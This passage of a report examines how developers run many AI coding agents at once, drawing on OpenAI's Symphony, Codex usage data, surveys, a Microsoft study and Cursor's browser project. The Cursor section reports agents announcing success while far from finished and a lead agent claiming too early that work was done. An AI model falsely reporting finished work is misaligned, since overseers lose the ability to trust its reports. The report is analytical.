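8. An accepted ticket goes to Merging. The agent waits for the automatic tests, repairs failures, reruns tests that fail at random, combines its work with changes that have landed in the meantime, and resolves any conflicts until its own change lands.

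Programmers call this arrangement a state machine because each ticket is always in one of a few states, and rules determine how it moves between them. The board shows where each task stands, so nobody has to remember which session was doing what, and automatic restarts get many stalled runs going again. Ordinary code does the scheduling, which uses no tokens, whereas the first Gas Town used agents for this.

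Symphony handles questions from agents less well. The specification requires only that a question not leave a run hanging forever, and for trusted settings it suggests failing the run immediately. A developer with five terminals would have answered the question, but under Symphony the person who writes the ticket has to anticipate it or find out from a failed run that the agent had one.

The limit of ten applies to the whole system, and teams can change it. Seven engineers with three to five sessions each would have 21 to 35 agents, so Symphony doesn't necessarily run more agents at once. OpenAI hasn't said how many its own teams ran. With the default settings, a ticket stops counting towards the ten when it reaches Human Review, so agents can keep adding to the work awaiting review however long reviewers take. OpenSymphony, an outside reimplementation, lists Human Review among its active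 states, so tickets awaiting review would still count towards its limit.

A ticket can cover much more work than one pull request. For a large job, an engineer asks for a plan, and after the engineer approves it, the agent turns it into a tree of dependent tickets. In OpenAI's example, the agents waited to upgrade React, the library behind the app's interface, until another agent had moved the project to a new build tool. In frantic.im's *Building Symphony*, a developer describes replacing a homemade framework through more than 20 tickets, grouped into phases that each started when the previous one finished.

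### The 500% increase

In their announcement, Kotliarskyi and colleagues report that landed pull requests rose by 500% on some OpenAI teams in the first three weeks. Taken literally, that is six times as many, which is how The Decoder reads it. Lopopolo had told Latent Space that Symphony raised productivity "five x". More importantly, Kotliarskyi and colleagues don't name the teams, say how many others used Symphony without such a rise, or give the number of pull requests the teams were landing before.

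Lopopolo's own team is the only one with a public starting rate, which was five to ten pull requests per engineer per day in January. Five or six times that would be 25 to 60 a day. In June, using the newer GPT-5.5, he gave a figure of 70 a week, or 14 per working day. Unless his figures are wrong, his team didn't sustain anything close to a fivefold rise from January. The 500% may come from teams that started much lower, where a large percentage increase is easier to reach, or from three unusually busy weeks.

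Lopopolo's article and the Latent Space interview both give the earlier rate as 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, or about 17 a week, so the June figure of 70 a week is about four times as high. Tessl gives the 3.5 as a weekly rate, which would make the rise twentyfold. The fourfold rise also covers several new models and every other improvement the team made, as well as Symphony. The jump in January shows how much a new model could do without a new orchestrator. A three-week comparison with no control group can't separate these causes.

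Pull requests also became easier to produce in ways that have little to do with finished features. One ticket can lead to several pull requests, agents file follow-up tickets that other agents pick up, and engineers now try ideas they would once have considered too minor. Counting only landed changes leaves out discarded experiments, but changes land more easily when agents do most of the reviewing.

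OpenAI reported nothing about defects, reversed changes or time spent on review. Lopopolo's remarks suggest that the reviews were short. He said that a review under Symphony should take little effort, and described glancing at a set of changes and sending it on. According to Tessl, by June he was spending roughly 30% of his time each on difficult or brand-new work, customers, and scheduling and staffing. If he handled the team's average of 70 pull requests a week in the remaining tenth of a 40-hour week, each would get three or four minutes. Those teams probably did land more changes, but the reported increase partly reflects how far they had taken people out of the process.

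### What they lost by steering less

Engineers who assign a ticket can't correct the agent halfway through. Kotliarskyi and colleagues write that agents sometimes failed completely to produce what was wanted. The team added end-to-end tests, gave Codex a way to operate the app in a browser, and improved the documentation so that the next attempt would go better. They had also made the first version too rigid by asking agents only to implement a task. They found that Codex could open several pull requests and act on review comments, so they began to give it objectives and let it decide more of the steps.

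They still use interactive sessions for ambiguous problems and for work that needs strong judgement and expertise. Lopopolo told Latent Space that two kinds of work take up most of his steering time. One is turning a design for something entirely new, with no existing screens to copy, into a working prototype. The other is the hardest restructuring of existing code, where he interrupts the agent most often. He said he was not good at describing everything a new project needs beforehand and often noticed what he had left out only as he watched the agent work, which he can't do when he hands it a ticket.

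According to OpenAI, handing routine work to Symphony lets engineers focus on a single hard problem at a time. That is close to Willison's limit of one significant change, though agents may be working on dozens of other tickets in the background. Lopopolo's ideal is to open his laptop twice a day and say yes or no. An article on the software author Martin Fowler's site, also called *Harness Engineering*, argues instead that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most and need not eliminate it. OpenAI's engineers seem closer to that approach than to Lopopolo's ideal, since they kept the difficult work for themselves.

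OpenAI describes failed attempts as nearly free, but that is true only for people who, as Pike pointed out, are shielded from the price of tokens. A customer who starts rejected work over from scratch pays for both attempts. Lopopolo has called it borderline negligent to use less than a billion tokens a day, and Latent Space estimates that a billion tokens costs about $2,000 to $3,000 at market rates.

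### Outside OpenAI

When the Latent Space hosts asked how Symphony's customers were feeling, Lopopolo said he thought it had none. OpenAI doesn't plan to maintain it as a product. By 23 April 2026 it had more than 15,000 GitHub stars, which are a kind of public bookmark, and Linear's founder had pointed to a jump in new workspaces around the release. Both are signs of interest, but they don't show how well Symphony works.

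Developers have built their own versions. logicalicy describes its *Symphony*, which runs Claude Code and takes tickets from GitHub, as a production implementation. Its additions to OpenAI's specification suggest what can go wrong when nobody is watching the agents. They include limits on how often an agent may continue or retry, a maximum cost per ticket, a detector for agents stuck in loops, and an emergency stop that software cannot clear. The program also saves abandoned work to a separate branch instead of deleting it. logicalicy gives no figures for output or quality.

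A team hoping to repeat OpenAI's results would also have to do the same preparation. The project's introductory page describes Symphony as an engineering preview for trusted environments, and says it works best in codebases that have already adopted harness engineering. Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear* says this involves a repository arranged for agents, automated tests, and guardrails that let Codex work with little supervision. Lopopolo's team spent months building these, starting from an empty repository. Most companies would have to add them to code that people had been writing for years.

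## How many agents people run at once: Codex data and surveys

OpenAI's engineers estimate, based on the people around them, that the comfortable limit is three to five sessions at once. According to OpenAI's usage records, most people who used Codex in a given week in early June 2026 never had two agents working at the same time.

### What OpenAI counted

Johnston and colleagues calculated each user's peak concurrency, the largest number of agents that person had running at once, in the week before 11 June 2026. They counted turns in different sessions as simultaneous if they overlapped for at least 30 seconds.

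Say a developer asks for a bug fix at 10:00 and the agent works on it until 10:12. At 10:05 she asks Codex a question in another session, which it answers by 10:07. Her peak for the week is two, even if she never runs two sessions at once again.

The paper compares people on personal plans, people on business and enterprise plans, and OpenAI's own staff.

| Group | Never had overlapping turns | Had at least two at once | How high the peaks went |
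|---|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | 63.9% | 36.1% | Most of those who overlapped peaked at two |
| Organisational accounts | 67.4% | 32.6% | Most of those who overlapped peaked at two |
| OpenAI staff | 10.7% | 89.3% | 28.6% of all staff reached five or more |

By subtraction, about 61% of OpenAI's staff peaked at two to four agents at once. Johnston and colleagues say that more than 10% of all users ran three or more at some point each week. Most outside users who ran agents in parallel peaked at two, so the share reaching three can't be much above 18% for individual accounts or 16% for organisational ones.

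These figures include people who aren't developers. Johnston and colleagues used a classifier to sort Codex users by what they mostly asked for, and software roles made up about two thirds of organisational users and a little under 60% of individual ones. The rest were students, product managers, marketers and others, and the concurrency results don't separate them from developers. If developers run agents in parallel more than the others do, the table understates how much developers do it.

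Codex may also attract keener developers than its competitors, which would push the figures the other way. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026) and found that 16% used Codex at work and 39% used Claude Code. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) found that 42% of those who mainly used Codex had agents write more than 80% of their code, compared with 32% of those who mainly used Claude Code. JetBrains suspects that Claude Code has become mainstream while Codex's higher quotas draw advanced users. The data don't show which of the two biases is larger.

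OpenAI's staff had the same models as everyone else, so something else must explain the gap in the table. Johnston and colleagues point to cheap usage, training and the sharing of methods inside the company. Staff also made far more use of skills, which are saved instructions for a recurring kind of task: 96.2% of them used at least one in the week, against 30.4% of organisational and 25.7% of individual users. Much like the prompt Willison refined before he ran six plugin upgrades at once, a skill saves the person from explaining the task again. But staff differ from customers in so many ways that the comparison can't show how much skills matter. The 28.6% figure also covers more than engineers, because almost everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, including the lawyers and recruiters.

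A lack of large tasks probably doesn't explain why so few outsiders ran more than one agent at once. In May 2026, 70.2% of sampled individual users sent at least one request that a model classified as taking an experienced person an hour or more, up from 35.4% in December. But an agent may finish an hour of human work in a few minutes, so some of these users may not have had time to start another agent before the first was done.

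### Seventy-one hours in a day

Johnston and colleagues also added up how long each person's agents worked in a day. Time when several agents worked at once counts once for each agent, so the total can exceed 24 hours. They excluded batch scripts. They also excluded gaps of more than 30 minutes between an agent's responses, because the agent was often waiting for the user. They kept shorter gaps, so an agent that waits 20 minutes for permission may count as working the whole time.

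At the 99th percentile, OpenAI's staff had recently reached about 71 hours of agent work a day. That equals almost three agents running around the clock, but no one supervises agents 24 hours a day. If all the work fell within a ten-hour working day, the average would be about seven agents at once.

A mixture seems more likely. If two agents keep running through the 14 hours when the person is away, they account for 28 hours, and the remaining 43 work out to a little over four agents at once during the day. Johnston and colleagues don't break the total down by hour, so these scenarios are only illustrations, but they show that the same 71 hours could come from someone within the three-to-five range or well above it. Either way, a person who spent ten hours only supervising would have about eight and a half minutes for each hour of agent work.

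These heavy users had increased their daily total by nearly 88% since 7 April, which implies a total of about 38 hours on that date. Daily totals outside OpenAI were much lower, but the 99th percentile was also growing, by roughly 25% for organisational accounts and 50% for individual ones.

### What a count of running agents leaves out

A session drops out of the count as soon as its agent stops. A developer with five open sessions has a concurrency of zero if all the agents have finished and are waiting for her to read their work. By this measure, a developer who always has an agent waiting, as Yegge described, looks less busy than one whose agents are all still working.

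The measure can also err in the opposite direction, by counting agents that nobody is watching. A developer who starts six long tasks and goes to lunch is counted as running six agents. Johnston and colleagues describe OpenAI's staff as overseeing a team of agents, but the records show only that the agents ran. The definition also doesn't mention subagents or orchestrators, so it is unclear how many of the agents in a high peak were started by a person rather than by other software.

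Some overlapping turns may involve little agent work. About 60% of Codex turns in the same week used an external tool, and the other 40% or so were presumably closer to a chat. Many of those were probably too short to meet the 30-second rule, but a slow answer to a question could still count as a second agent.

A weekly peak is also a poor guide to how many agents someone runs in an ordinary hour. On 11 June the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of agent work in total, which three agents running at once would complete in 50 minutes. Half of those employees had 2.5 hours or less, and only about one in ten never ran agents at the same time during the week. Most staff therefore ran several agents in bursts, and many who reached a peak of two, three or four must have spent most of the day with one agent running or none.

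### What surveys ask

Surveys could fill some of these gaps by asking people how many agents they were keeping track of, but the published ones from 2026 mostly ask about other things.

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April. In their current work, 69% report using a single agent, 17% several specialised agents and 16% several overlapping or coordinated ones. The question is about the kind of set-up, not the number of agents running at once, so the 69% is not directly comparable with the Codex data, even though a similar share of outside users there, about two thirds, never ran agents at the same time. Someone with five Claude Code sessions open could reasonably answer "a single agent", since all five are the same product. Someone who has one conversation with an agent that calls on subagents could just as reasonably choose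 "coordinated".

People with several agents used them more often: 85% of those with specialised agents and 77% of those with coordinated agents used them daily, compared with 54% of those with one agent. Stack Overflow also found that 60% of respondents don't let agents change systems without approval, so they have to stay available during the session.

Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* (2026) reports a median of five agents and a mean of 10.7, with a few very large answers, up to 256, pulling up the mean. Temporal sells software for coordinating agents and other long-running programs. The question on the chart is "How many agents are your team running, approximately?", although the text says the median respondent "is using" five. Temporal doesn't report team sizes, so any team totals can't be converted into agents per person. The counts may also include agents that don't write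 code, since some respondents used theirs for customer support. All 554 people in the final sample already used agents, so the median doesn't cover developers who don't.

In Temporal's survey, people who thought their company did well with agents ran a median of five at once, and everybody else ran a median of four. This difference is weak evidence that running more agents helps, because 84.5% of respondents rated their own company above its competitors.

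Burk (2026) ran an independent survey of 199 respondents for *State of Agentic Coders (Q1 2026)*. The largest group, 31%, wrote prompts, reviewed the resulting code and made targeted fixes. He concluded that most developers weren't running several agents under an orchestrator, despite the impression social media gives. He said he had reached fewer people than he wanted. His finding fits the others, but a survey of that size adds little to Codex's records.

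Even the share of people who use agents at all depends heavily on who is asked and how. In Stack Overflow's survey, 50% used agents at work at least weekly. JetBrains put the figure at 90% one to three months later. Its respondents were all professional developers, while Stack Overflow's included executives, researchers and students, and JetBrains asked about coding agents in particular. Growth over those months can hardly explain a 40-point gap. Since large surveys can differ this much on whether people use agents, a median number of agents from any one survey deserves little weight unless respondents were told what counts as an agent, whose agents to count and over what period.

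### Tools, agents and "brain fry"

Several surveys count the AI tools developers use, which is easy to confuse with the number of agents they run at once. *We're All Juggling 4 AI Tools Now and Pretending That's Normal* (Chris, 2026) reports that in a poll of more than 900 developers by *The Pragmatic Engineer*, Orosz's newsletter, 70% used two to four AI tools and another 15% used five or more. A developer who uses Copilot for small edits, Claude Code for larger ones and ChatGPT for questions uses three tools but may never run two agents at once. *The Pragmatic Engineer* also reports that engineers now have to coordinate and switch context more often, but that doesn't show how many agents they run.

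*When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, *Harvard Business Review*, 2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. It defines "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond what a person's mind can handle. Of the respondents who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026).

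The sample covers many occupations. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), who blogs about technology and work, reports that 51% of respondents were women, a much higher share than among software developers. HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees* lists human resources staff among those most likely to report the problem. Probably few of the respondents were running coding agents in separate worktrees.

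The survey asked people how many AI tools they used at the same time and how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that AI tools had raised their productivity. Isarta's *Brain Fry* gives the average answers as 3.3 for people with one tool, 3.8 with two, 4.1 with three and 3.7 with four or more. These averages don't show whether the peak at three tools is related to the three to five sessions that OpenAI's engineers reported. A second tool has to be learned and often means copying material between programs, while a second session of the same agent mainly adds another task to remember, so each kind of load could have its own limit.

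The averages also compare different people, not the same people before and after adding a fourth tool. People whose tools aren't helping much may be the ones who try a fourth. Respondents with four or more tools still rated the benefit about as highly as those with two, and higher than those with one. The scores are opinions about productivity, and nobody checked them against the work.

Axios reports that the workers most at risk of brain fry were those who used several tools or oversaw several agents. It also reports that Julie Bedard, the study's lead author, said the firm began the research partly because it saw the problem in people regarded as high performers. Willison similarly described being worn out by 11 a.m. after directing four agents on four different problems. However, people who oversee several agents could also be more tired because they take on the most work.

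## Microsoft Research: fourteen interviews and a controlled test

In June 2026, Long and colleagues asked 14 experienced users at Microsoft Research how they keep up with their agents, which usage records and surveys reveal little about. They built a tool based on the answers and tested it with 16 developers in August.

### What the experienced users ran

Each interview lasted an hour. Participants shared their screens and walked the researchers through a real project they had worked on with several sessions open. All of them used coding assistants more than three times a day, and ten had worked in parallel more than 30 times. On average, they estimated that they spent 45.3% of their coding time with several sessions, 48.6% with one and 6.1% without AI, though three people put their parallel share at 80% or more.

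Eight of the 14 participants typically had three sessions active, and most worked with two to four. The largest number they reported ever having active ranged from three to eight, with five people reporting five and one reporting eight. One participant also described a cloud set-up for distributing small, isolated issues across 20 sessions.

These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's records of running agents, because the interviews covered overlapping sessions, even those at different stages. Someone with three sessions might have had one agent working and two waiting for a reply. The participants were recruited for their experience, so their usual three sessions can't represent developers in general, but the figure suggests that even with practice, most of them had not gone far past the number that Cherny and OpenAI's engineers reported.

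Participants started the extra sessions to fill waiting time, but all 14 said coordinating and monitoring them took real effort.

### Five practices

Long and colleagues grouped what people did to cope into five practices, whose initials spell PILOT: planning, isolating, logging, observing and triaging.

Participants did their **planning** before starting any agents, breaking a vague goal into smaller tasks. They commonly picked one task to watch closely and left the others to check later. One participant gave every agent the same kind of handoff, with the specification, the previous state of the project, the plan and the work already done. Another used a prompt called "grill me" to have the plan challenged before going ahead.

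**Isolating** meant keeping sessions from interfering with one another. Eleven of the 14 participants divided the code and the tasks so that agents would not touch each other's output, and one used worktrees to protect other people's branches. Two went further and kept parallel sessions in separate projects. One set no such boundaries and dealt with merge conflicts afterwards, but another had found that reconciling overlapping work in one repository took longer than doing the tasks in sequence.

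**Logging** meant writing down what a session had done. Seven people kept text files for this, and one had a file for each task that listed the plan, the attempts so far and the remaining work. The files helped people remember and gave the next session context. One participant read many of these files and reported not looking at the code.

**Observing** mostly meant arranging windows. Ten of the 14 participants could see every session without switching screens. Five of those ten split their main screen between two to four sessions, and the small windows made details easy to miss. The other four of the 14 gave each agent a full screen and had to leave one session to look at another.

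**Triaging** meant working out which session to deal with next. People looked for signs that an agent had finished, had asked a question, had hit an error, or was taking suspiciously long. In one case, a deployment that should have taken two or three minutes was still going after ten.

### Missed questions and lost recall

Questions and errors were the signals participants missed most reliably, although both needed an immediate response. When an agent stops to ask something, a small animation in its window stops moving, and the question may be at the end of a long log. Participants periodically returned to a session and found it had been waiting for an answer, which one called wasting the agent's time.

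Cherny relied on system notifications for this problem, but one interviewee, who was running three sessions, occasionally missed alerts while absorbed in one of them. In a survey before the later experiment, 11 of the 16 participants, who were less practised than the interviewees, agreed that they often missed an agent finishing, stalling or getting blocked.

The other recurring problem was memory. After concentrating on another window, one interviewee came back to the first and could neither remember nor find their instructions to Copilot, the coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Of the 16 respondents to the later survey, 11 found it hard to recall what a session had already done, and 15 had difficulty reconstructing why an agent had made its decisions. Fourteen found it mentally taxing to switch between sessions to check on them.

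Reducing one of these two problems makes the other worse. A developer who concentrates on one session leaves questions unanswered in the others, while one who keeps checking all of them has to rebuild the context each time. Adding a session worsens both problems, which helps explain why the interviewees, despite their experience, mostly kept to two to four.

### The tool and the experiment

ParallelPilot is a web application that runs beside the developer's usual terminals and editor. The developer pastes in a set of tickets, and a language model looks for tasks that would change the same file or depend on each other's results, then proposes which agent should do each task and in what order. In the paper's example, one ticket fixes the page numbering of a ticket list and another adds an export function. Both change the same file, so the plan gives them to one agent, one after the other.

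Each agent works in its own copy of the repository. While the agents run, the tool records their conversations, and a smaller model summarises them. A dashboard shows a card for each task, and the card blinks if the agent asks a question, reports an error or goes quiet for too long. When an agent reports that it has finished, the card prompts the developer to check the result before marking the task done.

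In the experiment, each of the 16 developers worked on one small project with ParallelPilot and another without it. The researchers varied which condition came first and which project was paired with each condition. The projects were a dating app and a shopping app, each with six tickets and 20 minutes of coding time. Two of the tickets required changes to the same file, two formed a chain in which one depended on the other, and two were independent. Without ParallelPilot, participants still had Copilot and could plan with it, open several sessions, create worktrees and take notes.

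| Average per participant, unless noted | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Participants who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Largest number of agents at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they felt they could comfortably supervise | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| "I noticed when an agent finished, stalled, or needed my input" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
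| Tracking every agent took a lot of mental effort (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control of the agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions successfully redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Tickets per minute rose by 63% because participants completed more tickets and spent less time. The gain was much smaller among people who completed all six tickets both times, whose average time fell from 15.87 minutes to 12.43, or about 28% more tickets per minute. By subtraction, the eight people who didn't finish without the tool had completed only 19 tickets, about 2.4 each. Much of the 63% therefore came from people who were struggling. Fifteen of the 16 participants described themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced in parallel work, so a developer with a well-tested routine might gain less.

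The rise in the number of agents is weaker evidence than it looks. ParallelPilot's plans use three agents by default, a number the researchers chose after the interviews, and participants reached an average peak of 3.25, so many may have accepted the suggestion. A plan that kept the two same-file tickets apart and respected the dependency could also run at most four agents at once, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone would have managed six. The "comfortable" figure of 4.00 is participants' forecast after 20 minutes with the tool, and it is higher than the number they had run on average.

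It is also unclear which part of ParallelPilot helped. Participants whose ratings of planning and coordination improved most tended to have the largest increases in tickets completed. Those whose monitoring ratings improved more tended to feel more efficient, but the researchers detected no link between those improvements and tickets completed. These findings are tentative because the study had only 16 participants and did not correct for multiple comparisons. One possible explanation is that avoiding overlapping work raises output, while the dashboard mainly makes the job less tiring.

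Some of that benefit may be possible without special software. Of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first, six said they applied what they had learned in their later session without it, particularly by asking about shared files and the order of tasks. If that helped them, it narrowed the measured gap.

### Noticing an agent and steering it

With ParallelPilot, people rated themselves much better at noticing when an agent needed them, by more than two and a half points out of seven. Their ratings of how much control they felt, how well their interventions worked, their trust in the output and their confidence in delegating did not rise significantly. The rating for successful redirection rose by only about a fifth of a point. A test with 16 people can easily miss a modest effect, so these results don't rule one out.

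A likely reason is that the dashboard reacts to questions, errors, silence and completion, and an agent busy building the wrong thing triggers none of these. One interviewee, a senior engineering manager, checked on agents much like junior staff in a daily meeting, asking whether the approach made sense as well as whether the work was moving. To judge the approach, a developer has to look at the code or question the agent closely. One participant in the experiment felt a pull to "just keep going forward" when the tool showed the plan, and was less likely to inspect the work in depth.

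ParallelPilot removed bookkeeping that had also been useful. Two participants said that checking each session by hand refreshed their memory of what the agent was doing and how far it had got. With an automatic overview, some people did less of this checking. One described the change as giving up an internal representation of the work, and another, who preferred working without the tool, ended up "not thinking as hard". Yegge had the same trouble on a larger scale when he had to ask his agents how features of his own software worked. Any remedy for lost recall that relies on summaries runs this risk, because a summary shows where a task stands without making the developer more familiar with the code.

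When the researchers asked which set-up made the output easier to verify, nine people saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

### How far the result carries

Participants did not have to review code, manage pull requests or merge anything. The researchers compared the recordings with the resulting code to confirm that each ticket reported as complete matched a real change, but they did not measure how well participants had verified the work. The experiment therefore leaves out review, which Willison, Ronacher and OpenAI's engineers all named as a limit.

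A rough calculation shows how much review time could matter. At the measured rates, a ticket took about 3.7 minutes without ParallelPilot and 2.2 minutes with it. If each ticket also needed ten minutes of review in both cases, the totals would be 13.7 and 12.2 minutes, and the gain would shrink from 63% to about 12%. The ten minutes are only an illustration, and the tool might also save some review time by preventing conflicting edits.

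The 20-minute blocks could bias the result in either direction. Most people can remember six tickets for that long. Over a longer day, with meetings and interruptions, people would forget more, so ParallelPilot's logs might help more than they did in the test. But people might also stop reading the summaries, or get so used to the blinking cards that they miss them. The fixed list of tickets also limited what the test could measure, since 14 of the 16 participants ran out of work when they had the tool.

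The participants worked at the company that built ParallelPilot and used it in person with a study administrator, which may have inflated their opinions, such as the dashboard's score of 6.88 out of 7 for usefulness. Politeness is less likely to have affected the number of completed tickets. However, participants also watched a five-minute video about the tool and the five practices before using it, and ParallelPilot used an extra model to plan the work. The 63% reflects the combined effect of the tool, the video and the planning model, and a short lesson plus a good planning prompt might have achieved some of it.

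### What a study with review would have to measure

A more realistic study would count a ticket only after someone had reviewed and merged the change. It would give participants more tickets than they could finish and assign them different numbers of agents, including one, instead of suggesting three. Counting merged tickets still wouldn't be enough, since people can approve bad work quickly.

Planting faults in the code is one way to find out what people miss. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a single coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. In one, the code was meant to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed such faults in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where the fault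 remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. A study of parallel agents therefore couldn't rely on ratings of trust or confidence to show what people missed.

Participants also spent longer on tasks where they recognised the fault, an average of 10.8 minutes against 5.8 where they missed it, although the longer time includes the repair. Those who fixed a fault went without typing for a larger share of the task, 62% against about 43%, which Dissanayake and colleagues think may reflect reading and reasoning. A developer with three other sessions would probably spend those pauses answering another agent. Nobody in this study did so, but giving the same planted faults to people running one, three or five agents would show whether they catch fewer as the number rises.

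The researchers would also have to measure the person's time accurately. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in which developers recorded how long their tasks took with and without AI. Some found this difficult because they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and METR (2026) concluded that its time measurements were unreliable for people who used several agents at once. If three sessions overlap for an hour, a researcher who adds up their durations counts that hour of the developer's time three times.

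In a separate analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff, METR (2026) avoided this by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting a window once if the person had typed a message in any session. This works for assigning and steering, but it may miss a developer who spends fifteen minutes reading a long set of changes without typing. To capture review, researchers would need something like the screen recordings that Long and colleagues had.

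In the same analysis, the employee with the highest average number of main agents, at least 2.32 at once, also had the largest estimated time saving. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. But the choice of task can matter, and METR cautions that people may fill extra sessions with lower-value work they would otherwise have skipped. Giving everyone the same tickets, as Long and colleagues did, solves that problem but doesn't make the results equally good. Some developers in METR's experiment said that the quality of their finished work, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI. Someone who doesn't know how many agents a participant had should therefore grade the code.

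*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested how well developers understood code that an agent had written for them. Sixteen developers each used one agent to make three successive changes to an existing program, and half had a diagram showing the parts of the project and what the agent had changed. All 48 attempts passed their tests within the time limit. On questions about the features they had just requested, the median score was 6.0 out of 16 with the diagram and 5.5 without it, even though participants could still look at the code. Language models graded the answers, with no independent human marker. All eight people with the diagram admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

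Every developer in that study would have looked fully successful if measured only by completed tickets. To study parallel sessions, researchers could ask participants the same sort of questions about each agent's work, then give them a bug to find a week later.

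## Many agents on one program: a browser, a compiler and a language port

The participants in Microsoft's experiment had six tickets and about three agents each, so they could have read all the code their agents wrote. In three larger projects of early 2026, an engineer working alone or almost alone ran between 16 and about 2,000 agents on a single program for a week or two. Wilson Lin at Cursor had them build a web browser, Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic had them write a C compiler, and Jarred Sumner, also at Anthropic, had them translate his program Bun from one programming language into another. Nobody could read code as fast as these agents wrote it, so each engineer needed another way to let the agents know whether their code was correct. Each also had to divide one program among many agents, which proved harder than handing out separate tickets.

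### Cursor's browser

Lin began the browser as a side project around November 2025. He writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that he first asked a single agent to plan a browser engine, the part that turns a page's code into what appears on screen, and kept telling it to continue. The agent lost track of its work and often announced success when it was far from finished. He then started agents by hand for the parts that could be done in parallel. They wrote more code, but the browser was not much better, because the agents could not exchange information.

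Cursor then made it an official research project with far more computing power. In Lin's first scheme, all agents were equal and recorded who was doing what in one shared file. Before changing the file, an agent had to take a lock that kept the others out until it was released. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, or wrote to the file without it. Lin wrote in Cursor's announcement of 14 January 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, that twenty agents got about as much done as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin next let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if someone else had altered the file in the meantime. The waiting stopped, but no agent would take on a difficult part of the browser. They made small, safe changes, and the project kept changing without making progress.

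Giving agents separate roles solved that problem but created others. When one agent planned everything at the start, each round of work lasted as long as its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't account for what the workers discovered. Lin then let a single lead agent plan, assign, review and merge, but it had too many jobs. It went to sleep at random, stopped running other agents, wrote code itself and claimed too early that it was finished.

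In the arrangement he kept, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes tasks but no code. If its area is too large, it starts subplanners, each responsible for one part, and these can start their own. A worker does one task in its own copy of the repository, with no information about the other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner that requested the work a note on what it did, any concerns and where it departed from the task. No agent has to wait for a file that all the others need. Lin also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were queuing for it. Gas Town kept such an agent, the Refinery, but had only dozens of workers.

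In an interview with Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin said that about 2,000 agents ran at the peak, roughly 300 on each of several large machines, and that each machine worked on its own part of the browser. The system ran for a week. Lin could stop it during a run but not steer it. He reported a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, but the repository had nearly 30,000 commits in all, so the average was below 180 an hour even if all of them were made that week.

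He influenced the work through the instructions he wrote before each run. When he told the agents to implement the web's published standards, they spent time on features that hardly any page uses. They largely neglected speed until he asked for it and set time limits. When he told them to "generate many tasks", they produced only a few, but when he asked for 20 to 100, they made a much more ambitious plan.

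#### Errors on purpose

Lin found that most commits caused no merge conflict, because the planners gave workers tasks that rarely overlapped. Ordinary mistakes caused more trouble. When he required every commit to be correct, one typing error could hold up the whole system, and many agents would try to fix it at once and get in one another's way. So he let small errors through and relied on other agents to fix them within a few commits. He reports that the number of errors stayed roughly steady, but he thinks such a system needs a separate "green" branch where an agent tidies up a snapshot before release.

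Cursor had published no such snapshot. Two days after the announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, Lin replied that his system could leave the repository incomplete for a while but did converge. At their peak rate the agents made 100 commits in six minutes, so the sample is too small to show that the browser never worked, though Cursor did announce it without giving readers a version they could run.

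Cursor then added build instructions. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reports that he followed them on 19 January and got a working browser window. Google's home page and his own blog were legible and looked mostly correct, with faults such as a huge plus sign near the search button. Pages ran no JavaScript because an agent had put the unfinished JavaScript engine behind a switch and left it off.

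Critics also disputed that the agents had built the browser from scratch. On Hacker News, nindalf pointed out that the project listed components of Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla began, and an existing JavaScript engine, although Cursor's chief executive had described a custom JavaScript engine. Another commenter objected that a listed component isn't necessarily in use, and Willison took the obvious display faults as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing engine. Lin agreed that the agents should perhaps have written some of the code they took from libraries, and blamed his instructions, which hadn't covered this. One agent had added the JavaScript engine as a stopgap because other agents were still writing the project's own. In a later run, which had a list of forbidden libraries, the agents also split the code into many independent parts. This badly broke the code,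 but they got it working again within days.

Lin gave the cost only in trillions of tokens. A figure of several million dollars has circulated, but a quotation on Hacker News shows that its author got it from a chatbot. A status screen from Lin's interview showed that one machine working on page styling had run for about 46 hours, completed 232 tasks and sent its models 12.9 billion tokens.

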